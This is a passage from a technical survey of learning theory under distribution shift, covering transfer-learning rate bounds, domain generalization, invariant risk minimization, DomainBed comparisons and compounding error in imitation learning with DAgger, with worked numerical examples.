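The best achievable rate also depends on label noise. A noise parameter κ_S, between 0 and 1, is a number for which some constant c satisfies

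Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h*(x)] ≤ c·ex_S(h)^κ_S

for every h in H, and κ_T is the same for the target. If a random tenth of the labels is wrong, a model's excess error is 0.8 times its rate of disagreement with h*, so κ = 1. If the probability of label 1 instead passes steadily through 1/2 at the true threshold, a threshold at distance z from it disagrees on a share of inputs proportional to z, but its excess error is proportional to z². Then κ = 1/2. The condition always holds with κ = 0, which therefore covers the hardest cases. Noise also links the two exponents, since ρ is at most γ/κ_S.

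Suppose that H has VC dimension d of at least 9, that ρ is at least 1, and that the learner has n_S source labels and n_T target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that for every learner, some pair of distributions with the given parameters makes its target excess error at least a constant times

min{ (d/n_S)^(1/((2 − κ_S)ρ)) , (d/n_T)^(1/(2 − κ_T)) }

with probability at least 0.02. The theorem covers noise parameters below 1 and samples large enough to bring the minimum down to 1/2.

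With d = 10, a million source labels, a thousand target labels and noise parameters of 0, the target data alone give a rate of 0.1, up to constants.

| ρ | Rate from the source data | Number of target labels with the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 180 |

The source data are the better sample when ρ is below 2.5. If the source labels had noise parameter 1 instead, this threshold would rise to 5.

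The minimum in the formula means that a learner who knew which sample was better could discard the other and lose only a constant factor. The proof uses tasks on d inputs, where the learner must work out from noisy examples which label is better at each input. Each example gives a little information about this, and the information from the two samples adds up to at most twice what the better sample provides. Adding the worse sample therefore helps no more than doubling the better one. When the noise parameters are 0 and ρ = 1, doubling a sample lowers the rate by a factor of only 1.4.

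### Matching the rate without knowing ρ

In practice the learner does not know which sample is better. It could train one model on each sample and keep the one with fewer errors on held-out target labels, but the size of the target sample limits the accuracy of this comparison. Suppose there is only one possible input, and its label is 1 with probability 0.52 in both domains. A model trained on unlimited source data predicts 1, which is the better answer. But with 100 target labels for training and 100 for validation, both sets contain a majority of zeros about one time in ten, and the learner then discards the correct source model.

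Hanneke and Kpotufe's algorithm avoids this by giving the source model the benefit of the doubt:

1. Find the model ĥ_T with the lowest observed target error.
2. Keep every model in H whose observed target error exceeds that of ĥ_T by no more than chance could explain.
3. Among these, return the model with the lowest observed source error.

The allowance in step 2 is roughly √(D·A) + A, where D is the share of the target sample on which the two models disagree and A is about d/n_T up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, h* passes this step. The returned model therefore has low source excess error, which can be used with ρ to bound its target excess error. Because the returned model also passes the target test, it is never much worse than a model trained on target data alone, even if no model is best on both distributions. The algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

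A related procedure chooses which labels to buy when source and target labels have different prices. It spends increasing budgets on both and stops when either sample is good enough. It tests the source sample by measuring how much the models that still fit it disagree on unlabelled target inputs. In the reverse direction with true threshold 0.2, these models disagree on up to half the target, so the procedure keeps buying labels until the target sample is good enough. If one model is best on both distributions, the total cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cheapest plan that uses only one kind of label, where γ measures the value of source labels.

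### When the best models differ

If the best source model h*_S is not the best on the target, more source data cannot remove its target excess error. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, prove that the source term in the minimum then becomes

(d/n_S)^(1/((2 − κ_S)ρ)) + ex_T(h*_S),

where ρ now compares each model's target error with that of h*_S. In the numerical example with ρ = 1, an excess error of 0.02 for h*_S raises the source rate from 0.003 to 0.023. About 25,000 target labels would achieve 0.02 without any source data.

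Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, describe transfer with two functions instead of an exponent. The weak modulus of transfer is the largest target excess error that a model can have when its source excess error is at most ε:

δ(ε) = sup{ ex_T(h) : ex_S(h) ≤ ε }.

In the running example, δ(ε) = 2ε for small ε. In the reverse direction with true threshold 0.2, δ(ε) = 0.3 + ε/2, which never falls below 0.3. Any bound on target error in terms of source error, including the λ bound, gives an upper limit on δ. Let ε_S and ε_T be the excess errors achievable on the source and target distributions from their own samples. The best guarantee in terms of δ is min{ε_T, δ(ε_S)}, which again uses only the better sample.

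The strong modulus includes the target labels. It is the largest target excess error among models that do well enough on both samples. In simplified form,

δ(ε₁, ε₂) = sup{ ex_T(h) : ex_T(h) ≤ ε₁ and ex_S(h) ≤ ε₂ }.

The resulting rate, δ(ε_T, ε_S), can be far better than the rate from either sample alone. Suppose there are two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals the first feature plus noise with variance 1. Each model multiplies one of the features by a number c. The features are always equal in the source but independent in the target, so the second feature is a shortcut.

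With a million source examples, a learner can estimate c to within about 0.001 but cannot tell which feature to use. A model that uses the second feature with c = 1 has a target excess error of 2. A hundred target examples are easily enough to identify the first feature as the right one, but estimating c from them gives an excess error of about 0.01. A learner that chooses the feature from the target data and estimates c from the source data has an excess error of about 0.000001.

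This gain depends on the class. If the models are all weighted sums of the two features, the learner can tell from the source data that the weights add up to 1, but it needs target data to determine how to divide them. With 100 target examples, the source data reduce the expected excess error from about 0.02 to 0.01, only a constant factor. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the two moduli always give the same rate when both the class and the loss are convex. A convex class contains every mixture of a good model and one that does well on the source but badly on the target. Some mixture is exactly at the limit of what the target data can exclude, and its source error is still low.

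Several common methods cannot guarantee the better rate:

- **Pooling** trains on both samples together. If the source labels are reversed and outnumber the target labels, its target error can be 1 even when target data alone would give 0.
- **Fine-tuning**, in the idealised form that Hanneke and Kpotufe analyse, picks the best target model among those that do well on the source. It fails if none of them suits the target.
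- **Robust validation** keeps the source-trained model unless it is clearly worse on target labels. It matches the better sample but cannot combine the two. In the two-feature example, if source training happens to pick the shortcut, this method discards everything learned from the source.

Their own algorithm forms one set of models that the source data cannot rule out and another that the target data cannot rule out. If the sets overlap, it returns any model in both. Otherwise, it returns the model with the lowest source error from a stricter target set. It does not require knowing the moduli, and it never does worse than the guarantee for the better sample. It is computationally efficient for linear regression but remains a theoretical procedure in general.

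### Rates for more flexible models

The results so far mostly concern classes of limited complexity. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume only that the target's label probabilities change smoothly with the input. The more likely label at each input must be the same in source and target, but the strength of the evidence may differ. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probabilities of label 1. The relative signal exponent r satisfies

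|p_S(x) − 1/2| ≥ C·|p_T(x) − 1/2|^r.

One of their examples is crowdsourcing, with many labels from the public and a few from experts. If r = 2 and C = 1, then wherever 60% of experts would choose a label, at least 51% of the public would choose it too.

For smoothness β and k features, n_S source examples are as useful as n_S^((2β + k)/(2rβ + k)) target examples, up to constants. With β = 1 and k = 2, a million public labels are as useful as 10,000 expert labels if r = 2, and as useful as 100 million if r = 1/2. Cai and Wei's adaptive classifier comes within a logarithmic factor of the best rate without knowing r or β. For each new input, it adds nearest neighbours from both samples one at a time and stops when the vote is too lopsided to be due to chance.

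Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, allow the more likely label to differ between source and target. Suppose 40% of patients have had a test, regardless of risk, and a health record is positive only if the patient is at risk and has been tested. A patient whose true risk is 0.5 then has a 0.2 probability of a positive record. A classifier trained on the records with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would label nobody as at risk. Reeve and colleagues use the source data to estimate the probability of a positive record, then use a small target sample to find the right cut-off in each of several regions of the feature space. This flexibility makes the rate slower.

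Even unlimited source data may be worth only a limited number of target labels. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study linear boundaries where the source boundary may tilt away from the target boundary by an amount up to τ. If s is the strength of the source signal in the target direction, the best possible excess error is, up to constants and for a fixed number of features,

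1 / ( n_T + s²/(1/n_S + τ²) ).

For s = 1 and τ = 0.05, source data can replace at most 400 target examples, and the first 400 source examples already provide half of that. The limit holds even if the learner knows the source distribution exactly, because several target boundaries are still consistent with it. Chen and Feng give a method that comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate without knowing s or τ.

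They also show that choosing better weights cannot always make up for misleading labels. On one class of tasks with reversed source labels, they compare flipping the labels to training a support vector machine on the original labels with any nonnegative weights. When the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, the weighted method's worst-case excess error is exponentially larger than the best achievable. This holds even if the learner knows the labels are reversed.

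In regression under covariate shift, combining source and target samples can give a faster convergence rate than either sample gives alone. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, let the target be uniform on [0, 1] and the source have density a·x^(a − 1), so source data are scarce near 0 when a > 1. For a = 5 and smoothness β = 1, and ignoring constant factors, a million source examples alone give a squared error of about 0.0027, 10,000 target examples alone give about 0.0022, and the two samples together give about 0.0007. The target sample supplies data near 0, and the larger source sample gives more accurate estimates elsewhere.

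Earlier work found no such gain because it considered the worst pair of distributions in a family. Zhou and Yang fix the pair and take the worst case only over the regression function and noise level. The gain occurs only if a exceeds 2 + 1/(2β) and the target sample is smaller than the source sample, but not by too much. The moduli of transfer do not predict this gain, since the class of smooth functions and the squared loss are both convex.

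### Choosing the class

Developers usually also have to choose the hypothesis class, for example by setting a network's width, and the exponent ρ varies with this choice. A larger class may fit the source better but require an extra boundary in a region where source data are scarce, which raises ρ.

For a nested series of classes, Hanneke and colleagues give a learner that matches the rate of the smallest class containing the best source model overall, or the rate from target data if that is better. Another class in the series may transfer much better, but no learner can reliably find it from the data. Their proof uses two classes of VC dimension 1 with different exponents, in an unknown order. With a million source labels, 100 target labels and exponents of 1 and 2, someone who knew the order could achieve a rate of 0.000001. Without knowing the order, no learner can guarantee better than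 0.001, up to constants. The models in each class differ only in small regions that both samples usually miss, so the data do not show which class has the lower exponent.

### Pretrained models and the number of target labels

Many theoretical results on pretrained models bound the target error by a sum of the form n_S^(−a) + n_T^(−b). More source data reduce the first term but leave b unchanged. In experiments, however, larger pretrained models often need fewer target examples. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) gives conditions under which b increases as source data grow.

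They split the pretrained model into a feature extractor and a head, and insert a small trainable function, the adapter, between them. Their main assumption, caulkability, is that some adapter in a given class makes the combined model a close approximation to the correct target function. Training then only has to find the adapter. If the head is Lipschitz continuous, the squared error falls like

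n_T^(−2β/(2β + 1)),

up to logarithmic factors, where β is larger for simpler adapter classes. With 10,000 target examples, raising β from 1/2 to 2 lowers the rate from 0.01 to about 0.0006.

The exponent improves if more source data produce pretrained models that need simpler adapters. The theorem assumes this, and Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to train a model so that the assumption holds. In one experiment, they adapted two image networks to clip-art pictures. The network with 68 million parameters worked best with a one-layer adapter, while the one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter. A test with image encoders attached to a language model gave similar results. Both experiments varied model size, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of more source data.

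## Bounds for unseen domains from several training domains

Most of the learners in the last section could use some target labels. In domain generalization, the learner trains on labelled examples from several domains but has no data from the target. For example, a laboratory may have blood samples from past patients, with every cell labelled by an expert, and want a model that works for the next patient.

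Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] in three training domains, whose thresholds are 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. A million labelled examples, split evenly, determine each threshold to within about 0.00001, but they put no limit on the error in a fourth domain. If the threshold there is 0.6, h_0.6 makes no errors. If the threshold is 0, its error is 0.6, and if every label is the opposite of what h_0.6 predicts, its error is 1. The training data are the same in all these cases, as in the impossibility theorems, so more examples from the three domains would not help.

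A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the fourth domain to the others.

| Assumption about the fourth domain | What follows |
|---|---|
| None | h_0.6 has an error between 0 and 1 |
| Its threshold is a random draw from the same distribution as the others | The threshold is outside the range 0.58 to 0.62 with probability 1/2 |
| It is a mixture of the three training domains | h_0.6 has an error of at most 0.02 |
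| Inputs are uniform, and inputs with the same label in all three training domains keep it | h_0.6 has an error of at most 0.04 |

The probability of 1/2 holds for any continuous distribution of thresholds. Four independent draws are equally likely to come in any order, so the fourth is the smallest or the largest half the time. With N training domains the probability is 2/(N + 1), so reducing it to 2% requires 99 domains.

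### Domains drawn at random

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, assume that all domains, including the target, are independent draws from one distribution over domains. Their predictor takes an input and the input distribution of the domain it came from. In practice, an unlabelled sample from the domain represents that distribution. They aim for low average error over random new domains.

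The journal version, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), gives a bound for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor f in the class satisfies

average error on new domains ≤ average training error + 2R + √( ln(1/δ)/(2N) ),

where N is the number of training domains and R is the Rademacher complexity of the predictors' losses on N examples, one from each domain. The number of examples per domain does not appear. With three domains and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.71, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000 domains.

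The 2011 bound assumes an unlimited unlabelled sample from the target and shows what more examples per domain can achieve. With n examples from each domain and Gaussian-type kernels, its error terms are, up to constants,

√( (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (1 + √ln(1/δ))/√N.

The first term is the error from estimating each domain's input distribution from n examples. It vanishes as n grows, but the second term does not.

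A simple example shows that this dependence on N is real. Suppose inputs are always uniform on [0, 1], but the true threshold is 0.6 in half of all domains and 0.2 in the other half. The average error of h_0.6 is 0.2. With three training domains, the probability that all of them have threshold 0.6 is 1/8, and then h_0.6 has training error 0 however large the samples are. Even a correct bound on the average error gives little information about any single domain, since an average of 0.02 is compatible with an error of 1 in one domain out of 50.

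Blanchard and colleagues also prove that their kernel method approaches the lowest achievable average error as N and n grow, with almost no assumptions about the distribution over domains. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the lowest achievable average error may be high. In the two-threshold case, unlabelled inputs carry no information about the threshold, so every predictor has an average error of at least 0.2, even though each domain has a threshold that classifies it perfectly.

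Unlabelled inputs are enough if a domain's input distribution determines its labelling rule. For instance, the inputs might be uniform on an interval whose position varies between domains, with the threshold always at the midpoint. This may also be roughly true in flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual blood cells, because experts label a patient's cells by looking at plots of the unlabelled measurements. In the 2011 experiment, Blanchard and colleagues trained on ten patients and tested on 25 others. Their method mislabelled 2.29% of cells, compared with 2.32% for a model trained on the pooled data without information about the patient.

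Wang, Lan and colleagues argue in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) for keeping domains separate, because the bound generally gets worse if we treat N domains of n examples as one domain of N·n examples. But a method with a worse upper bound can still have the lower error, and pooling did almost as well in this experiment. According to *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), it is still an open question when methods that use the domain's input distribution work and how to detect their failures.

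### Mixtures of the training domains

If the target is a mixture of the training domains, any single model's target error is a weighted average of its errors on those domains. A model that does well on all of them therefore does well on every mixture. The problem is harder if the learner has only a separate model for each domain, as happens in speech recognition, where the original recordings may no longer be available.

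In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh assume that the learner knows the input distribution of each of k sources and has a model h_i with loss at most ε on source i. They also assume that the same function gives the correct labels in every domain. Averaging the models' outputs with fixed weights can fail badly, even when each model is perfect on its own source. Suppose source A is uniform on [0, 0.6], source B is uniform on [0.6, 1], and the correct label is 1 below 0.6 and 0 above it. A model that always outputs 1 is perfect on A, and one that always outputs 0 is perfect on B. Any fixed weighted average of the two outputs the same number z for every input. On an equal mixture of A and B, its average absolute loss is ½(1 − z) + ½z = ½.

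Their solution is to let the weights depend on the input. At input x, model h_i gets the weight

z_i·p_i(x) / Σ_j z_j·p_j(x),

where p_i is the density of source i. In the example, this rule uses only A's model below 0.6 and only B's model above it, so its loss is 0.

If the learner knows the mixture's proportions, it can use them as the z_i. For a convex loss, the combined model's loss at x is then at most the weighted average of the individual losses at x. Multiplying by the target density, Σ_j z_j·p_j(x), cancels the denominator in the weights. Integrating over x then shows that the combined model's expected loss on the target is at most the average of the models' losses on their own sources, weighted by the z_i, and this average is at most ε.

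With unknown proportions, equal z_i guarantee only a loss of kε. But for any δ > 0, some choice of z achieves a loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture, after a small adjustment that makes the rule continuous. The proof has three steps:

1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some z gives the combined model almost the same loss on every source.
2. By the argument for known proportions, its loss on the mixture with proportions z is at most about ε.
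3. That loss is an average of nearly equal numbers, so each of them is at most about ε. The same then holds for every other mixture.

This z depends on the labelling function. For a rule that must work for every labelling function consistent with the source models, Mansour and colleagues prove only a bound of 3ε.

They gave no method for finding z. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, search for it by solving a series of convex problems. The search may stop at a local optimum, but one can check whether it has found the best solution. They also allow label probabilities to differ between domains. Their regression bound is about cε if, for any input, no label is more than c times as likely in the target as in any source. No finite c exists if two sources give the same input different labels with certainty. *Multiple Source Adaptation and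 the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) extends the original guarantees to targets that are not mixtures.

Sicilia and colleagues adapt the λ bound to such targets. For any proportions a_i that add up to 1, and with M ranging over mixtures of the sources S_i,

err_T(h) ≤ Σ a_i·err_i(h) + ½ min_M d_HΔH(M, T) + ½ max_ij d_HΔH(S_i, S_j) + Σ a_i·λ_i,

where λ_i is the joint error of source i and the target. The maximum depends only on unlabelled source inputs and is the theoretical reason for aligning the training domains' features with one another. It can also make the bound useless. Let one source be uniform on [0, 0.5], another on [0.5, 1], and the target on [0, 1]. The target is an exact mixture, so every model's target error is the average of its two source errors. But half the divergence between the sources is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

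### Invariant risk minimization

A learner may hope to find a relation between features and labels that also holds in domains unlike any mixture. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) looks for a feature map g for which one classifier β is optimal in every training domain:

minimise (1/N) Σ err_i(β∘g), subject to β having the lowest err_i(β′∘g) of all classifiers β′, for every i.

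This objective requires the features to predict the label in the same way in every domain, whereas domain-adversarial training makes the features equally distributed across domains. Because the constraint is hard to enforce exactly, in practice training adds a penalty on the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to β, which is zero when β is optimal for that domain.

The best-known benchmark uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the training domains, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, but in the test domain the relation between colour and label reverses. The best possible model that ignored colour would be right 75% of the time in both the training and test domains.

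Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training domains invariant risk minimization needs. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. The invariant features equal y·μ_c plus Gaussian noise, with the same μ_c and variance in every domain. The d_e environmental features equal y·μ_i plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_i² in domain i. The learner has unlimited data from N domains but observes the features only through an input x, from which they could all in principle be recovered. The optimal invariant predictor uses the invariant features as well as possible and ignores the environmental ones.

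Their main theorem assumes that x is a linear function of the features and that g is linear too.

- **At most d_e domains.** If the means μ_i are linearly independent, some g that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has strictly lower error and logistic loss than the optimal invariant predictor. The objective therefore prefers it.
- **More than d_e domains.** Under two further conditions, every g that satisfies the constraint with a nonzero β ignores the environmental features.

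An example of failure has two training domains and two environmental features. All variances are 1, both labels are equally likely, and the single invariant feature has mean y. The environmental features have means (2y, 0) in one domain and (0, 2y) in the other. Their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both domains, so it predicts the label in the same way in each. Adding this sum to the invariant feature lowers the error from 16% to 4% in both domains. In a new domain with means (−2y, 0), the resulting model has an error of 72%.

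The two further conditions concern ways to write one domain's mean as a weighted sum of the others, μ_i = Σ α_j·μ_j (the proof uses sums of d_e terms). The coefficients α_j must not add up to 1, and the ratio

(σ_i² − Σ α_j·σ_j²) / (1 − Σ α_j)

must differ between at least two domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that these conditions fail only in exceptional cases, and conclude that the objective selects the optimal invariant predictor if and only if N > d_e.

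With exactly d_e + 1 domains, however, the ratio condition can never hold, because the means satisfy only one linear relation, up to scale, and it gives every domain the same ratio. The theorem's conclusion can also fail. One example has the same invariant feature, z_c, and a single environmental feature, z, with mean y and variance 1 in the first domain and mean 1.5y and variance 2 in the second. The score 2.414·z_c + z equals the log-odds of the label given that score in both domains, so it satisfies the constraint. Its error is 9.6% in the first domain and 8.1% in the second, compared with 15.9% for the invariant predictor. In a new domain where z has mean −3y and variance 1, its error is 59%. With d_e + 2 or more domains, the conclusion holds for almost all parameters, so the general requirement is one domain more than the theorem states.

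Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the theorem with six environmental features. With fewer than six domains, the method behaved like plain training, which minimises average error over the training domains, and failed when the environmental correlations reversed. With more than six it did much better, and in some runs it found the invariant solution with exactly six. Training does not always reach the non-invariant solutions that score better on the objective. Training with the method was also unstable, and often reached the same solution as plain training unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty and learning rate.

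For nonlinear features, they prove that there is a predictor that almost satisfies the gradient penalty and matches the invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs. It uses the environmental features everywhere except close to the training domains' means. With 1,000 environmental features, it can differ from the invariant predictor on as few as three training inputs in 100 trillion. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves almost exactly like a plainly trained predictor, and its error can exceed 97% if the correlations reverse strongly enough. The theorem does not show that training will find such a predictor.

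Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems. It can then do worse on new domains than plain training.

### DomainBed and plain training

The best-known comparison of such methods is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven image data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared plain training with eight other methods, including domain-adversarial training and invariant risk minimization, which they had helped develop. For each data set, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and held-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

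Choosing among the 20 settings also requires an assumption about the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three procedures:

- Validating on held-out examples from the training domains assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- Validating on a whole training domain left out of training assumes that domains are random draws from a common distribution.
- Validating on the test domain itself needs labels that a real user would not have, so they treated these results separately.

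They concluded that carefully implemented plain training was state of the art on all the data sets. It also beat the best earlier published averages on four of them:

| Data set | Best earlier result | Plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Some of this advantage probably came from the larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 for the last three data sets, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. Those three data sets have only four domains each, which leaves three for training, far too few for the linear theorem if images have even a handful of environmental features.

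### Separating label proportions from features

A recent bound separates changes in the proportions of the labels from changes in the features that belong to each label. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, compare a held-out domain T with a mixture S of the other training domains. Let π_T(c) and π_S(c) be the shares of label c, err_S,c the source error on that label, and T_c and S_c the feature distributions for it. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between features, then

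err_T ≤ err_S + Σ_c |π_T(c) − π_S(c)|·err_S,c + L·Σ_c π_T(c)·W₁(T_c, S_c).

Suppose the model misclassifies 2% of the examples with each label, the distribution of features for each label does not change, and the share of label 1 rises from 50% to 90%. The bound is 0.02 + 0.016 + 0 = 0.036, and the true error is 0.02.

The last term depends on labelled target data, which the learner does not have for a new domain. Yeom and colleagues train on some domains and test on a held-out one, which helps to the extent that the new domain resembles those already seen. They also prove that the average W₁ distance in the last term is at most the sum of an alignment loss, a measure of how spread out the features are, and the diameter of the feature space. But no W₁ distance can exceed the diameter, so this inequality would hold without the other two terms. It therefore does not show that lowering the alignment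 loss brings the feature distributions closer together.

Yeom and colleagues' training method, RC-Align, may still work well. They report that it outperforms the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on tests in which label proportions and features change together. This suggests that specialised methods have improved since DomainBed, which did not focus on changes in label proportions. However, they were testing their own method, and DomainBed showed how much such rankings depend on the network and on how researchers choose the settings.

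## Error growth when a policy's own actions change its data

In the settings so far, the target distribution did not depend on the learned model. But a robot or a game-playing program affects its own target distribution, because its actions help determine what it sees next.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state of a system. Imitation learning trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes the training distribution as the expert's states and the test distribution as the learner's states. The expert's action in a given state stays the same, so the difference between the two distributions is covariate shift, and the learner's own mistakes cause it.

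*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car learning to stop at a yellow light. Drivers who brake at one moment usually brake at the next, so in the demonstrations the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. A policy that relies on this pattern may brake once by mistake and then keep braking because it has just braked.

De Haan and colleagues attributed such failures to causal confusion, in which the policy misidentifies what caused the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner observes every relevant variable in these cases, so cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited data from all states and a policy class that contains it. In their view, the failures come from limited data or too small a policy class, and they are severe because the remaining errors occur where they lead to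 more errors.

### How one mistake can cost the rest of the task

The horizon is the number of steps in a task. Its usual letter is T, which from here on stands for the horizon and not the target distribution. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π. Let ε be the probability that π disagrees with the expert on the expert's own states, averaged over the T steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

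J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

To see why, let the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same chance events. They stay together until their first disagreement. If ε_t is the probability of disagreement at step t on the expert's states, the first disagreement happens at step t with probability at most ε_t. From then on the learner can lose at most 1 per step, or T − t + 1 in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

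Σ (T − t + 1)·ε_t ≤ T·Σ ε_t = T²ε.

The bound treats every disagreement alike, whether the policy has lost control or is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) reports that the 2010 paper has an example with cost (1 − εT)·J(expert) + T²ε. A car has the same cost if it drives into a ditch at the first step with probability Tε, makes no other mistakes, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in the ditch. Its average error per step is ε, but with probability Tε it incurs the maximum cost of T. If the expert's cost is 0, the bound is exact.

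Growth is almost as fast in an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each output in a sequence from the one before. Suppose every output is 0 or 1 and should repeat the previous output. Given the correct previous output, the model is wrong with probability ε. At test time it receives its own previous output instead, so one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake reverses it. The expected number of wrong outputs is

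T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε).

The table compares these cases for ε = 0.001.

| Effect of a mistake | Extra cost, T = 100 | Extra cost, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, and the policy recovers at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reverses all later outputs (Kääriäinen) | 4.7 | 284 |
| Permanent, equally likely at every step | 4.9 | 368 |
| Permanent, and always at the first step | 10 | 1,000 |

The last row equals T²ε. At T = 1,000 the bound is vacuous, because no policy can cost more than 1,000.

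### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much, because a good expert rarely shows how to recover from a mistake. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, collects labels in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
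2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the new examples to all earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, it returns the policy that does best on validation data.

The expert may also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with states a better policy would never reach.

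The guarantee has two parts. The first concerns a policy that disagrees with the expert with probability ε on its *own* states. Consider hybrid policies that follow the learner for some number of steps and the expert for the rest. Letting the learner control one more step changes the total cost only if the two disagree there. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding the changes over all T steps gives

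J(π) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε.

The extra cost grows linearly with T if u does not depend on T. This recoverability condition requires that the expert be able to return to normal within a few steps of a wrong action. With ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 0.5 at T = 100 and 5 at T = 1,000. In the ditch example, even the expert cannot recover, so u = T and the bound is T²ε again. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

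The second part shows that DAgger finds a policy with low error on its own states. Each round supplies a new loss function, the average disagreement with the expert on that round's states. Training on the data from all earlier rounds is a no-regret method if the losses are strongly convex and at least as large as the classification error. Averaged over N rounds, the policies therefore do almost as well as the best single policy chosen afterwards, whose average loss is ε_N. So at least one of them has a loss of about ε_N or less on the states it visits. With on the order of uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, the total extra cost is at most u·T·ε_N plus a constant.

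ε_N may be larger than the ε of behaviour cloning. It covers the states that all the intermediate policies visited, and a simple class may imitate normal driving well but recoveries badly. DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in each recorded state, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many tasks because people must give quick answers without feeling the effect of their controls.

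Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games. In Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered a kart using the pixels of a 25 × 19 image, with a human as the expert. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar. With SMILe, an earlier method that gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

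In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Four linear classifiers used 27,152 features to choose which buttons to press, and each round added 5,000 examples to the training data. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's policies travelled 2,980 units on average when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never included getting past one from close up.

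In a third experiment, the model read handwritten words one letter at a time and used its previous prediction to help with the next. The data set had about 6,600 words. Without the previous letter, accuracy was 82%. Training with the correct previous letter raised it to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Only a small part of each input depended on the model's own predictions, so one mistake was less likely to lead to others than in the games.

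### Reweighting when the expert covers the learner's states

If the expert visits every state that the learner visits, new labels may be unnecessary. Let C be the largest ratio of the learner's state density to the expert's. A policy with error ε on the expert's states then has error at most Cε on the states it visits itself, so the earlier bound gives an extra cost of at most u·T·C·ε. Spencer and colleagues combine this with the general bound as min(TCuε, T²ε). For ε = 0.001, T = 1,000, u = 1 and C = 10, the combined bound is 10, while the general bound alone is 1,000.

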